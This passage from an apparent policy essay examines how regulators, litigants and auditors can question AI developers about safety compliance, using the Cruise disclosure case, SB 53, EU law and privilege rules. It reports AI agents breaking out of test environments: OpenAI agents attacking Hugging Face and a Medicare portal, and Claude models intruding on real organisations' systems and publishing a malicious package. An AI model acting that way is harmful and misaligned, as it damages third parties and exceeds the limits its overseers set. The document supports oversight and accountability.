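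The limits on legal questions in an American lawsuit come mainly from the rules of procedure. Under Rule 36, the hospital can request admissions about facts, the application of law to fact, and opinions about either. The 1970 advisory committee note says the rule does not cover questions of law unrelated to the facts of the case. The hospital could therefore ask the developer to admit that its model is a "frontier model" as SB 53 defines the term, but not that SB 53 requires testing before internal use, because that concerns the statute alone.

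"Admit that you violated SB 53" is a borderline request because, although it applies law to facts, a judge might consider it a bare legal conclusion. Arguing over whether the request is allowed is rarely worthwhile, since the developer can deny the violation, while falsely denying a number in its own log would be risky. American lawyers therefore have nearly the same reason as European officials to ask for the number.

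### What an auditor can conclude

Financial auditors often find signs that a client has broken a law. Under International Standard on Auditing 250, a court or another authorized body ultimately decides whether an act breaks the law. Auditors ordinarily lack the legal competence to settle the question.

An auditor who suspects a breach must find out what happened, normally discuss it with management, and consider how it affects the accounts. If management cannot show that the company complied, the auditor may need legal advice. The auditing standard also requires management to state in writing that it has disclosed all known or suspected breaches that could affect the accounts. Including suspected breaches is sensible because it lets managers disclose a problem without conceding that the company broke the law.

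The standard applies to financial audits, but an auditor of a safety case could follow the same approach. In the network-attack example, the auditor might report that the framework called for a second review after any successful attack, that the attack succeeded in three runs, and that it found no record of a second review. It could add that, in its opinion, the developer departed from the framework. It should not say the developer broke the law unless it labels this as an opinion and identifies whose legal advice it relied on.

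Some legislators ask auditors for an opinion on compliance. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit of whether they meet their duties under the Act. A favourable opinion does not prevent the European Commission from finding a breach.

### The same subject in two wordings

The following table assumes that the developer from the network-attack example sells its model in Europe and the United States and is legally required to assess it before release. The EU column assumes that courts would apply the cartel cases to the AI Act. The audit column assumes that the contract covers the subject.

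| Asks for a fact | Asks for a legal conclusion | EU request | US lawsuit | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many runs did staff start before 20 March, and how many reached the protected machine? | Did you fail to assess the model as the law requires? | The developer must give the counts but may refuse to say that it failed in its duty | It must admit or deny the counts, and will deny the failure | The auditor can check the counts but should leave the breach to a court |
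| Please supply the run log and all messages about the excluded runs. | Please supply all documents showing that you concealed results. | It must hand over the log and messages, but could refuse to label them as proof of concealment | It must produce the log and messages, and may reply that nothing shows concealment | The auditor can read the log and messages; a request for proof of concealment will probably produce nothing |
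| What rule did the engineer use to exclude runs, and when did she write it? | Why did you unlawfully hide the successful runs? | It must give the rule and date, but may refuse to state an unlawful purpose | A witness can explain the exclusions and deny hiding anything | The auditor can compare the date of the rule with the dates of the successes |
| Who received the three successful results before release, and when? | Was the company negligent in releasing the model? | It must give names and dates but may refuse to concede negligence, which the Commission can use to justify a fine | It must disclose who knew, and will deny negligence | The auditor can report who knew and what they did next |
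| On what date did the first customer use the model? | Did you unlawfully place the model on the market before assessing it? | It must give the date but may refuse to concede the breach | It can admit the date and deny that the release was unlawful | The auditor can set the release date beside the test dates |
| How much computing power did you use to train the model? | Does the model meet the legal definition that brings it under the law? | It must give the figure, and has little reason to withhold the classification, which admits no breach | It must answer both, because applying a definition to a model is a proper request | The auditor can do the calculation and state its assumptions |
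| Had staff used the model internally before the tests? | Does the law require tests before internal use? | It must say whether staff used the model, but its opinion of the law is not a fact | It must answer about the use, and can object to the pure question of law | The auditor can report the use and take legal advice on the duty |

The row on computing power shows that a legal question can be worth asking. If the developer agrees that the law covers its model, the examiner can stop arguing about scope and move on to the tests. Asking about concealment has no comparable benefit, because the developer can deny it and withhold the messages that would have shown what the engineer did.

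### "Did you follow your own safety framework?"

When a framework is voluntary, asking a company whether it followed the framework is asking whether it kept its own promise. In California, SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so the company's answer also bears on whether it broke the law. Answering "no" comes close to admitting a violation, and answering "yes" is risky because the law forbids misleading statements about whether a developer follows its framework. A careful lawyer will suggest an answer such as "we are confident that we complied", which tells the examiner that the company is confident but very little about what it did.

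OpenAI gave an answer of this kind in February 2026. It had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February and treated it as its first with "High" cyber capability under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release breached SB 53. It argued that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, in case the model deceived or worked against its overseers, and that OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place.

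OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests, which measure something related when no direct test exists, and that internal experts had confirmed the finding. The Midas Project disputed that the tests could show the model lacked long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had backed SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

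The two sides disagreed about very few facts. OpenAI had itself announced the "High" classification. Whether the framework required the safeguards depends on how a court would read one clause, which is a legal question now that the statute makes the framework binding. Whether the model had long-range autonomy is mostly a judgement, because OpenAI had no definitive test for it. An examiner who asked only "did you comply?" would hear the same arguments again. These questions would produce more:

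- Which version of the framework applied on 5 February, and which safeguards against misalignment were working on that date?
- Where did staff first write down that those safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, and on what date?
- Before the release, did anyone at the company read the clause differently in writing?
- Which proxy tests did staff run, what were the results, and what result would have counted as long-range autonomy?
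- What had the internal experts seen when they confirmed the finding?

The date of the narrow reading matters for the same reason as the date of the engineer's exclusion rule. OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing if a memo from the previous autumn already contained that reading than if it first appeared after staff had classified the model as "High". Even an early memo would not settle what the framework requires, because a court might give more weight to how an outsider would understand the published text than to what staff privately meant by it.

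SB 53 exempts reasonable statements that a developer makes in good faith about its compliance, but it doesn't exempt the developer from its duty to follow the framework. The memo could therefore help OpenAI defend what it said about its compliance more than the release itself, because an honest misreading might excuse only the statements.

In Europe, a developer takes less legal risk by answering whether it departed from its framework. The Code of Practice is voluntary, so admitting a departure would not be admitting a breach of the AI Act, and the Commission would still have to prove one. The developer would therefore have a weaker case for refusing to answer.

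### When the facts amount to the breach

SGL Carbon argued that there is no real difference between being made to confess to an infringement and being made to confess to the facts that prove it. This is a serious objection to the distinction. In *DB v Consob*, the Court of Justice accepted much the same argument for individuals when it extended their right to silence to questions of fact.

How far the objection applies to a safety law depends on the duty. If the law requires "adequate" testing, the developer can admit to 200 runs and three successes and still argue that its testing was adequate. If the law sets a deadline, the developer has much less room to argue once the facts are known. Suppose a developer must report an incident within 15 days, and it tells the Commission that staff discovered the incident on 1 June and that it sent the report on 30 June. Neither date is an admission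 by itself, but together they show that the developer took 29 days to report.

The EU courts would probably require the developer to give both dates. In *Mannesmannröhren-Werke*, the company had to list the meetings and who attended them, which must have helped considerably to prove a cartel. The Court of First Instance answered the objection by saying that a company can still show that the facts it supplies have a different meaning. For example, the developer could argue that the event on 1 June was a harmless fault that became reportable only on 20 June. The Commission would also have to prove intent or negligence before imposing a fine.

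A single factual answer can come closer to a complete admission. If the law requires a particular test before release, a developer that admits it did not run the test has very little defence left. In its case against SGL Carbon, the Commission argued that a company may refuse to answer only if the reply would by itself expose the company to a penalty. The Court of Justice did not say whether it accepted this standard. Under it, a developer might be able to refuse to say whether it ran the test, at least where nothing else about the breach was in dispute.

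The Commission could get the same information by asking for a dated list of every test staff ran before release. If staff had not run the test, it would be missing from the list. Mannesmann had to provide similar lists of meetings. The Commission could also ask for the test report, if the law requires the developer to keep one. A court is unlikely to let a developer refuse to say whether a compulsory document exists, because regulators could not then enforce the duty to write it.

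Critics can fairly object that this lets companies withhold little more than an explicit admission that they broke the law. The courts have accepted this for companies because cartels would otherwise be very hard to prove. AI developers hold an even larger share of the evidence about their models. A developer can still contest the law while stating the facts: "We did not run this test before 20 March. We deny that the law required it for this model." An examiner should accept that answer, because it puts on record that the test was not run before that date and leaves only the legal question for a court.

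## How disclosure is avoided, and how answers are checked

A developer can keep an important fact from an examiner without refusing to answer. Cruise, a self-driving car company in which General Motors (GM) held about 79%, did so in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. The case is the best-documented example from an AI developer because Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that quotes many messages from Cruise employees.

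### The Cruise accident

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, the driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Early news reports left out the Nissan and blamed Cruise. Within minutes the company had a 14-second video showing that the Nissan had hit the pedestrian first, and its executives spent much of the night trying to correct the story. The video ended before the Cruise car dragged her, and Cruise did not mention the dragging in its press statement at 12:53 a.m. Quinn Emanuel found that the people who wrote the statement did not yet know she had been dragged.

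At 3:45 a.m. the director of systems integrity wrote on Slack that the car had driven forward one or two car lengths after the collision. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car as it moved, and he replied, "I believe so". More than 100 people joined a crisis meeting at 6 a.m., where staff discussed how the car had dragged the pedestrian. By 6:28 a 45-second video of the dragging was on Slack. According to Luu's detailed published notes on the investigation, the chief executive and the head of communications decided at a 6:45 meeting not to change the press statement or give the media the full video.

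Cruise staff then briefed officials. They planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions.

| Time on 3 October | Officials | What they saw of the full video | Did Cruise staff bring up the dragging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | The mayor's transport adviser | Unclear, because the connection was poor | No |
| 10:30 a.m. | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency | Nothing after the impact | No |
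| 11:30 a.m. | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol | Disputed | No |
| 3:30 p.m. | San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | All of it, several times | No, but the officials noticed it and asked |

The last meeting supports Cruise's claim that its staff were willing to discuss the dragging. It also shows how much the plan depended on a home internet connection. At the NHTSA meeting, the presenter paused the video at the impact and never restarted it. A Cruise lawyer at the meeting messaged a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that the agency would probably have questions once it received the full video.

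Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. At 2:37 it filed a written report that left out the dragging of the pedestrian, although the form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging had drafted the report. Staff changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" before filing, but nobody discussed whether to add the dragging.

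A follow-up report was due ten days after the accident. The paralegal asked on Slack whether there was any news about the incident, particularly the pedestrian's condition. A colleague replied that there was none, referring only to her condition. The paralegal took this to mean that there was no news about the incident either, and filed the same account again. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

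### What the investigation found, and the penalties

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. It found that over 100 employees knew about the dragging before the briefings began, including some who gave them. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead regulators.

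The investigators interviewed no officials, and some people Cruise had laid off declined to speak to them. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the investigation quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. An examiner who receives a commissioned report should therefore ask who the clients were, what they told the firm to look at, and whose files it did not search.

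The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October 2023, partly because of how the car had behaved and partly because the company had failed to disclose it. Fortune (2024) reported that the company lost much of its leadership and about a quarter of its workforce. Cruise also faced a possible $1.5 million fine in California and had offered to pay $75,000 instead.

Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty over the two incomplete reports and accepted at least two years of extra reporting. It had also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. In November, the company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Prosecutors deferred the case for three years, provided Cruise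 kept to the agreement.

Cruise thus admitted to providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, ten months after its own law firm, Quinn Emanuel, had found no proof of an intent to mislead. The findings may be compatible, because the criminal charge concerned one written report, while Quinn Emanuel was judging the company's whole response and had not finished reading the documents. Companies also sometimes accept charges to avoid a trial. But an official who closed the case after reading the report Cruise commissioned would have missed a crime the company later admitted.

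### Answers that leave something out

Some Cruise employees believed that NHTSA's form covered only the collision and not the car's later movement. Quinn Emanuel disagreed, and the form's wording suggests the firm was right. A developer often has a fair reason to narrow a question, since a broad one can take months to answer and the law may not cover everything the examiner wants. The examiner can ask the developer to state its limits in writing and say whether it knows of anything important just outside them. Someone else may also hold a record with different limits. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions in the attack on its systems by OpenAI's agents. An examiner could use that list even if OpenAI chose to discuss only certain dates.

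Technical terms can hide a fact even from people who know what they mean. Two Cruise employees recalled telling the DMV that the car had entered a "minimal risk condition", the DMV's own term for a safe, controlled stop. An expert might have inferred that the car had tried to pull over, but not that there was a woman underneath it. Specialists use such terms to save time, usually without meaning to conceal anything. The simplest response is to ask for the same account without the term. For a word such as "success" in a test log, the examiner can ask two outsiders to classify the runs separately, using the developer's definition and the raw transcripts. If their classifications differ, the definition is too loose to rely on.

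When an examiner asks what staff did, a company may describe what its policy tells them to do. Cruise had a written playbook for major accidents. If a regulator had asked how the company responded to such accidents, a lawyer could have handed over the playbook without lying. But one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned it on the night of the accident because it was "too manually intensive". Lawyers often have a copy of the policy but may not know what staff did. The examiner should ask what staff did on the last three occasions, then look for the records that the procedure would have produced, such as dated approvals. Junior staff who had to carry out the procedure are also useful witnesses.

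Developers can also report only some of the evidence, as in the example of the 150 excluded runs. On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for video from nine cameras. Three days later, after discussing technical and legal concerns, Cruise showed it a nine-minute film from six cameras. The missing views included the lower front cameras, which had recorded the impact and the dragging most clearly. DMV officials noticed and asked for the nine-camera video, which Cruise uploaded that day. They could object because they knew how many cameras there were. An examiner of test results likewise needs a complete list of runs, and should draw the random sample from it personally. Rerunning some of the tests is better still, because the developer cannot select the new results in advance.

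Misleading answers are hardest to catch when they are literally true. At the NHTSA meeting, participants discussed rescuers telling Cruise to keep the car still, and someone remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Witnesses disagree about whether the Cruise presenter or a NHTSA official said it first, but several recalled that the presenter said it or agreed with it. He was probably thinking of the rescue, but an official who did not know that the car had dragged the pedestrian could easily have concluded that it had never moved. Cruise staff worried about this three weeks later.

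An examiner can guard against this by stating the conclusion and asking the company to confirm it: "So the car did not move after it hit her?" A person who has been careless will usually correct the mistake, while one who wants to mislead has to lie directly. The examiner should still compare the answer with the sensor data or with the account of someone who was there. In the Cruise case, the police had followed the car back to the company's garage and firefighters had lifted it off the pedestrian, so both could have described where it came to rest.

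### Delay and the Medicare portal

Developers can easily defend a delay in disclosure because early information is often wrong. During a test on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics in a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reported that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, by email to a publicly listed address. That was 84 days after the breach and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out. OpenAI said the agent had not accessed personal health records.

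On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney. Sam Altman declined to appear, so the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, went instead and began with an apology. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Asked why nobody had contacted ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He did not defend either decision. He told the committee that OpenAI now notifies the organisations concerned even when it has only partial information, and that it had reported a more recent breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

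Wanting more facts is a legitimate reason to wait, and an examiner can test whether it explains a particular delay. The examiner can ask on what date an employee first saw evidence of the breach, who decided to wait, and what the company learned between that date and 10 September that it put in the notice. If staff already knew in August everything the notice contains, the search for facts does not explain the delay. The examiner can check the answers against the dates on internal messages.

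The victim's own records are the usual outside check, but they were a weak one in this case. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might not have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. When the victim may never notice a breach, a reporting deadline works best if it starts at the first suspicion and the company can correct its report later. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting because it would set clear expectations.

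### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A test transcript may show how to break into a hospital's network or reveal a training method that competitors would copy. These are good reasons to limit who sees the transcript, but they rarely justify withholding it from everyone.

The examiner can ask for a list of what the developer removed and why, and then have a trusted person read the full version, as METR did with Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. In an American lawsuit, a judge can issue a protective order that forbids the other side from sharing the documents.

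If the developer will not yet show anyone the full file, the examiner can ask for its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, so anyone who later obtains the file can recalculate the code and confirm that the file has not been edited since the developer supplied the hash. This check cannot establish whether the original file was complete or truthful.

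### Tests that go through lawyers

Cruise employees began many of their messages about the accident with "ACP", which apparently stands for attorney-client privilege. The letters were also in the name of the Slack channel that more than 200 people joined and left during the response. Legal professional privilege protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client seeking legal advice. It is useful because a company that cannot speak frankly to its lawyers is more likely to break the law by accident.

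But a label does not make a message privileged. One engineer telling another that a car moved forward is probably not asking for legal advice. The US Supreme Court decided in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers, but not the facts themselves. If the engineer in the network-attack example emailed the developer's lawyer about the three successful runs, the hospital suing the developer might not be able to read the email, but it could still ask the engineer how many runs had succeeded.

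The privilege is a bigger obstacle to outsiders seeking test results when a law firm hires the testers, because the company can then argue that the results were part of its legal advice. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike through a law firm after the Hugging Face attack. This arrangement is common after a security incident, since the company may really need advice about lawsuits.

American courts look at why a company commissioned an investigation when deciding whether the company can withhold it. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that an internal investigation is privileged if obtaining legal advice was one of its significant purposes. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had overseen it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway. By that reasoning, a developer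 could not withhold the results of a routine safety test by having a lawyer order it, since the company needs the test to decide whether to release the model. The results of a test that staff designed only after someone threatened to sue would be easier to withhold.

Legal privilege is narrower under European law. The Court of Justice has held in competition cases that it covers communications with independent lawyers entitled to practise in Europe, but not with a company's in-house lawyers. If the Court applied the same rule to the AI Act, the Commission could read a developer's emails to its general counsel, and possibly those to an American law firm.

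When a company claims privilege over test results, the examiner should ask who ordered the test, whether staff would have run it anyway, who else received the results and where the raw logs are. In an American lawsuit, the company must describe what it is withholding in enough detail for the other side to challenge the claim, and a judge can read the disputed documents in private. An examiner with access to the model can often avoid the argument by repeating the test. A company can also give up some of its protection. Cruise showed prosecutors certain privileged documents under a limited waiver, and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California counted this in Cruise's favour.

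### Contracts that keep people quiet

An evaluator's contract may forbid it from publishing a bad result, or even from revealing that it tested the model. Some restrictions are sensible, because the evaluator may have seen trade secrets and its draft may contain errors.

The examiner should ask the developer which outside groups have tested the model, including any that published nothing, and what each contract prevents them from saying. A regulator with the power to compel answers can then ask the evaluators the same questions, as the FTC plans to do with METR. An examiner without that power can ask the developer to waive those restrictions so that the evaluators can answer. If the developer refuses, another evaluator may be able to repeat the test.

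Companies have restricted their own employees in similar ways. Until May 2024, former OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped these terms after journalists reported them.

Whistleblowers are valuable because they can reveal a fact that no examiner thought to ask about. California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a contractor like the one who photographed the trail of blood behind the Cruise car would not qualify. The EU's whistleblower directive, which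 the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act, also protects contractors and former employees.

Fear of being sued over trade secrets can deter people as much as fear of losing their jobs. A 2016 US federal law protects anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation, but not someone who gives the same document to a newspaper.

Whistleblowers can be wrong, and some have only secondhand information. One person told Quinn Emanuel that a Cruise employee had come out of the DMV meeting saying something like "we dodged a bullet". Neither this person nor another interviewee who described a similar remark had been at the meeting. The investigators also found a text message about the remark, but its author later said he had not heard it himself. An examiner should treat an account like this as a lead and ask the whistleblower where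 the records are and who was in the room.

### Records that nobody kept or read

No one can say for certain which video the DMV saw on 3 October. Nearly all the Cruise staff at the meeting remembered playing the full version, but one agreed with the officials that they had not. Cruise's security analysts examined the presenter's computer but could not settle the question. Nobody seems to have recorded the meeting. The company's accident database was also of little help, because it recorded who had opened it but not which photographs they had looked at.

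Companies delete records, or never make them, for ordinary reasons such as the cost of storage and the privacy of the people in them. The examiner should ask for the written deletion rule, its date and the date staff last applied it. Deleting logs under a rule from the previous year is much less suspicious than deleting them the week after a request arrives. Copies may survive with whoever received the file, with the cloud company that ran the computers or with an outside evaluator. In American federal courts, a judge who finds that a company destroyed electronic records to keep them from the other side can let the jury presume that the records were unfavourable to the company.

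A developer may also have a complete record that nobody has read. On 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April.

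Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, believed the test environments were sealed off, and the models were told so in their prompts. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

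If an examiner had asked Anthropic in June whether its agents had ever entered an outside system, an honest employee would have answered, "not that we know of". The answer can change as the company keeps looking, so an examiner needs to ask again. By October, Anthropic reported in its share prospectus that four models had reached real systems, one more than in July. According to ECO, the EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic had also had incidents.

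Random samples are a poor check for events this rare. If an examiner had read n of the 141,006 runs, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the six would have been about

1 − (1 − n/141,006)^6

For 1,000 runs, the chance is about 4%. For a 95% chance, the examiner would have needed to read roughly 55,000. Searching the network records for connections to outside addresses would have been much quicker, and Irregular or an internet provider might have held some of those records independently of Anthropic.

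When the developer does the search, the examiner can test it. For example, the examiner can add ten invented intrusions to the transcripts, without telling the staff where they are, and count how many the staff find. If they find only six, the examiner has reason to think they have missed real ones too. This test is especially useful for very large searches. KBC reported that Anthropic told the Australian committee it had found no breaches like OpenAI's in a review of "hundreds of millions of transcripts". The strength of that evidence depends on what share of breaches the review's method would catch.

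Searching old records is expensive. OpenAI is reviewing tests by its agents back to November 2025. Information Age reports that the company is using about 7,000 processors to help search some 50 petabytes of data, which costs more than $500,000 a day, and that it has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. A smaller developer might not be able to afford such a search, which is one reason to require good logs and live monitoring from the start.

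### When withholding pays

A company that cares only about money gains by withholding a fact if

G > p × F

where G is what it gains by withholding the fact, p is the chance that someone finds out, and F is everything it would then lose, including fines, lawsuits and customers.

Suppose disclosing the three successes in the network-attack example would cost the developer $20 million by delaying the release. If the chance of discovery is 10%, withholding them pays unless being caught would cost the developer more than $200 million. If better checks raise the chance to 50%, that threshold falls to $40 million. California's maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation would not be enough even if discovery were certain, so most of the deterrence would have to come from other consequences of being caught. Losing its permit almost certainly hurt Cruise more than the $2 million it paid in federal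 penalties.

The inequality doesn't explain the Cruise case well. The company had sent NHTSA the full video an hour before it filed the report that left out the dragging, so the agency was almost certain to find out. A company that had made the calculation would have described the dragging. But the inequality applies to a single decision-maker who knows all the facts, and at Cruise the people who knew about the dragging did not write the report. A larger fine might have persuaded the company to have a lawyer check such reports properly, but the fine alone would not have made the paralegal who wrote the report aware of what was missing.

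OpenAI's conduct in Australia does not fit well either. The company reported a breach that the government might never have discovered, though only after the Hugging Face attack had drawn attention to OpenAI's agents.

The inequality may describe individual managers better than companies. A manager may get a bonus for shipping a model on time, while the shareholders pay most of any fine. Requiring a named person to sign the answer puts some of the risk on someone who can check whether the answer is true.

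### Whether punishment discourages candour

The main objection to punishing developers for what they disclose is that they will search less thoroughly for problems. Anthropic searched its records and published what it found, and regulators on two continents soon questioned it. A competitor that never searched would have had nothing to report. Staff may also write blander test reports and dissents if they expect to hear them read out in court. Luu thinks most large technology companies would have been less open than Cruise was, and their lawyers could see Cruise's experience as a reason not to become more open.

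How strong this effect is among AI developers is unknown, but other industries have taken it seriously. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to a system that NASA runs. The aviation regulator generally cannot use these reports to punish them, and it waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and meets some other conditions. These protections exclude accidents and crimes. The US Environmental Protection Agency also reduces or waives much of the penalty for companies that find a violation themselves, disclose it within 21 days and correct it. Such schemes lower G in the inequality. If protection cut the cost of honest disclosure in the network-attack example from $20 million to $5 million, the loss needed to deter concealment at a 10% chance of discovery would fall from $200 million to $50 million.

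Legislators can also limit how officials use a report. They might forbid a regulator to use an incident report as evidence of the breach it describes, but let the regulator prove the same facts from the logs. The developer can then report early without giving the regulator an admission to use against it. However, without that admission, a guilty company may escape if the logs are poor. It would therefore make sense to protect only prompt, complete reports, not later answers to direct questions.

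Companies have another reason to report a fault when the penalty for hiding it is harsher than the penalty for the fault itself. The federal penalties against Cruise were for its reports, not for the collision, in which the police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault. Prosecutors also gave the company credit for making its investigation public and its witnesses available. Cruise could probably have avoided both federal penalties by adding one sentence about the dragging to its first report.

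Penalties for concealment can still give a company a reason not to look for problems, because it cannot conceal what it does not know. If Anthropic had never reviewed its 141,006 runs, it would not have known about the intrusions and could not have concealed them. Legislators who punish concealment heavily therefore also need to require developers to search their test records. Otherwise, cautious lawyers may advise developers not to read them.
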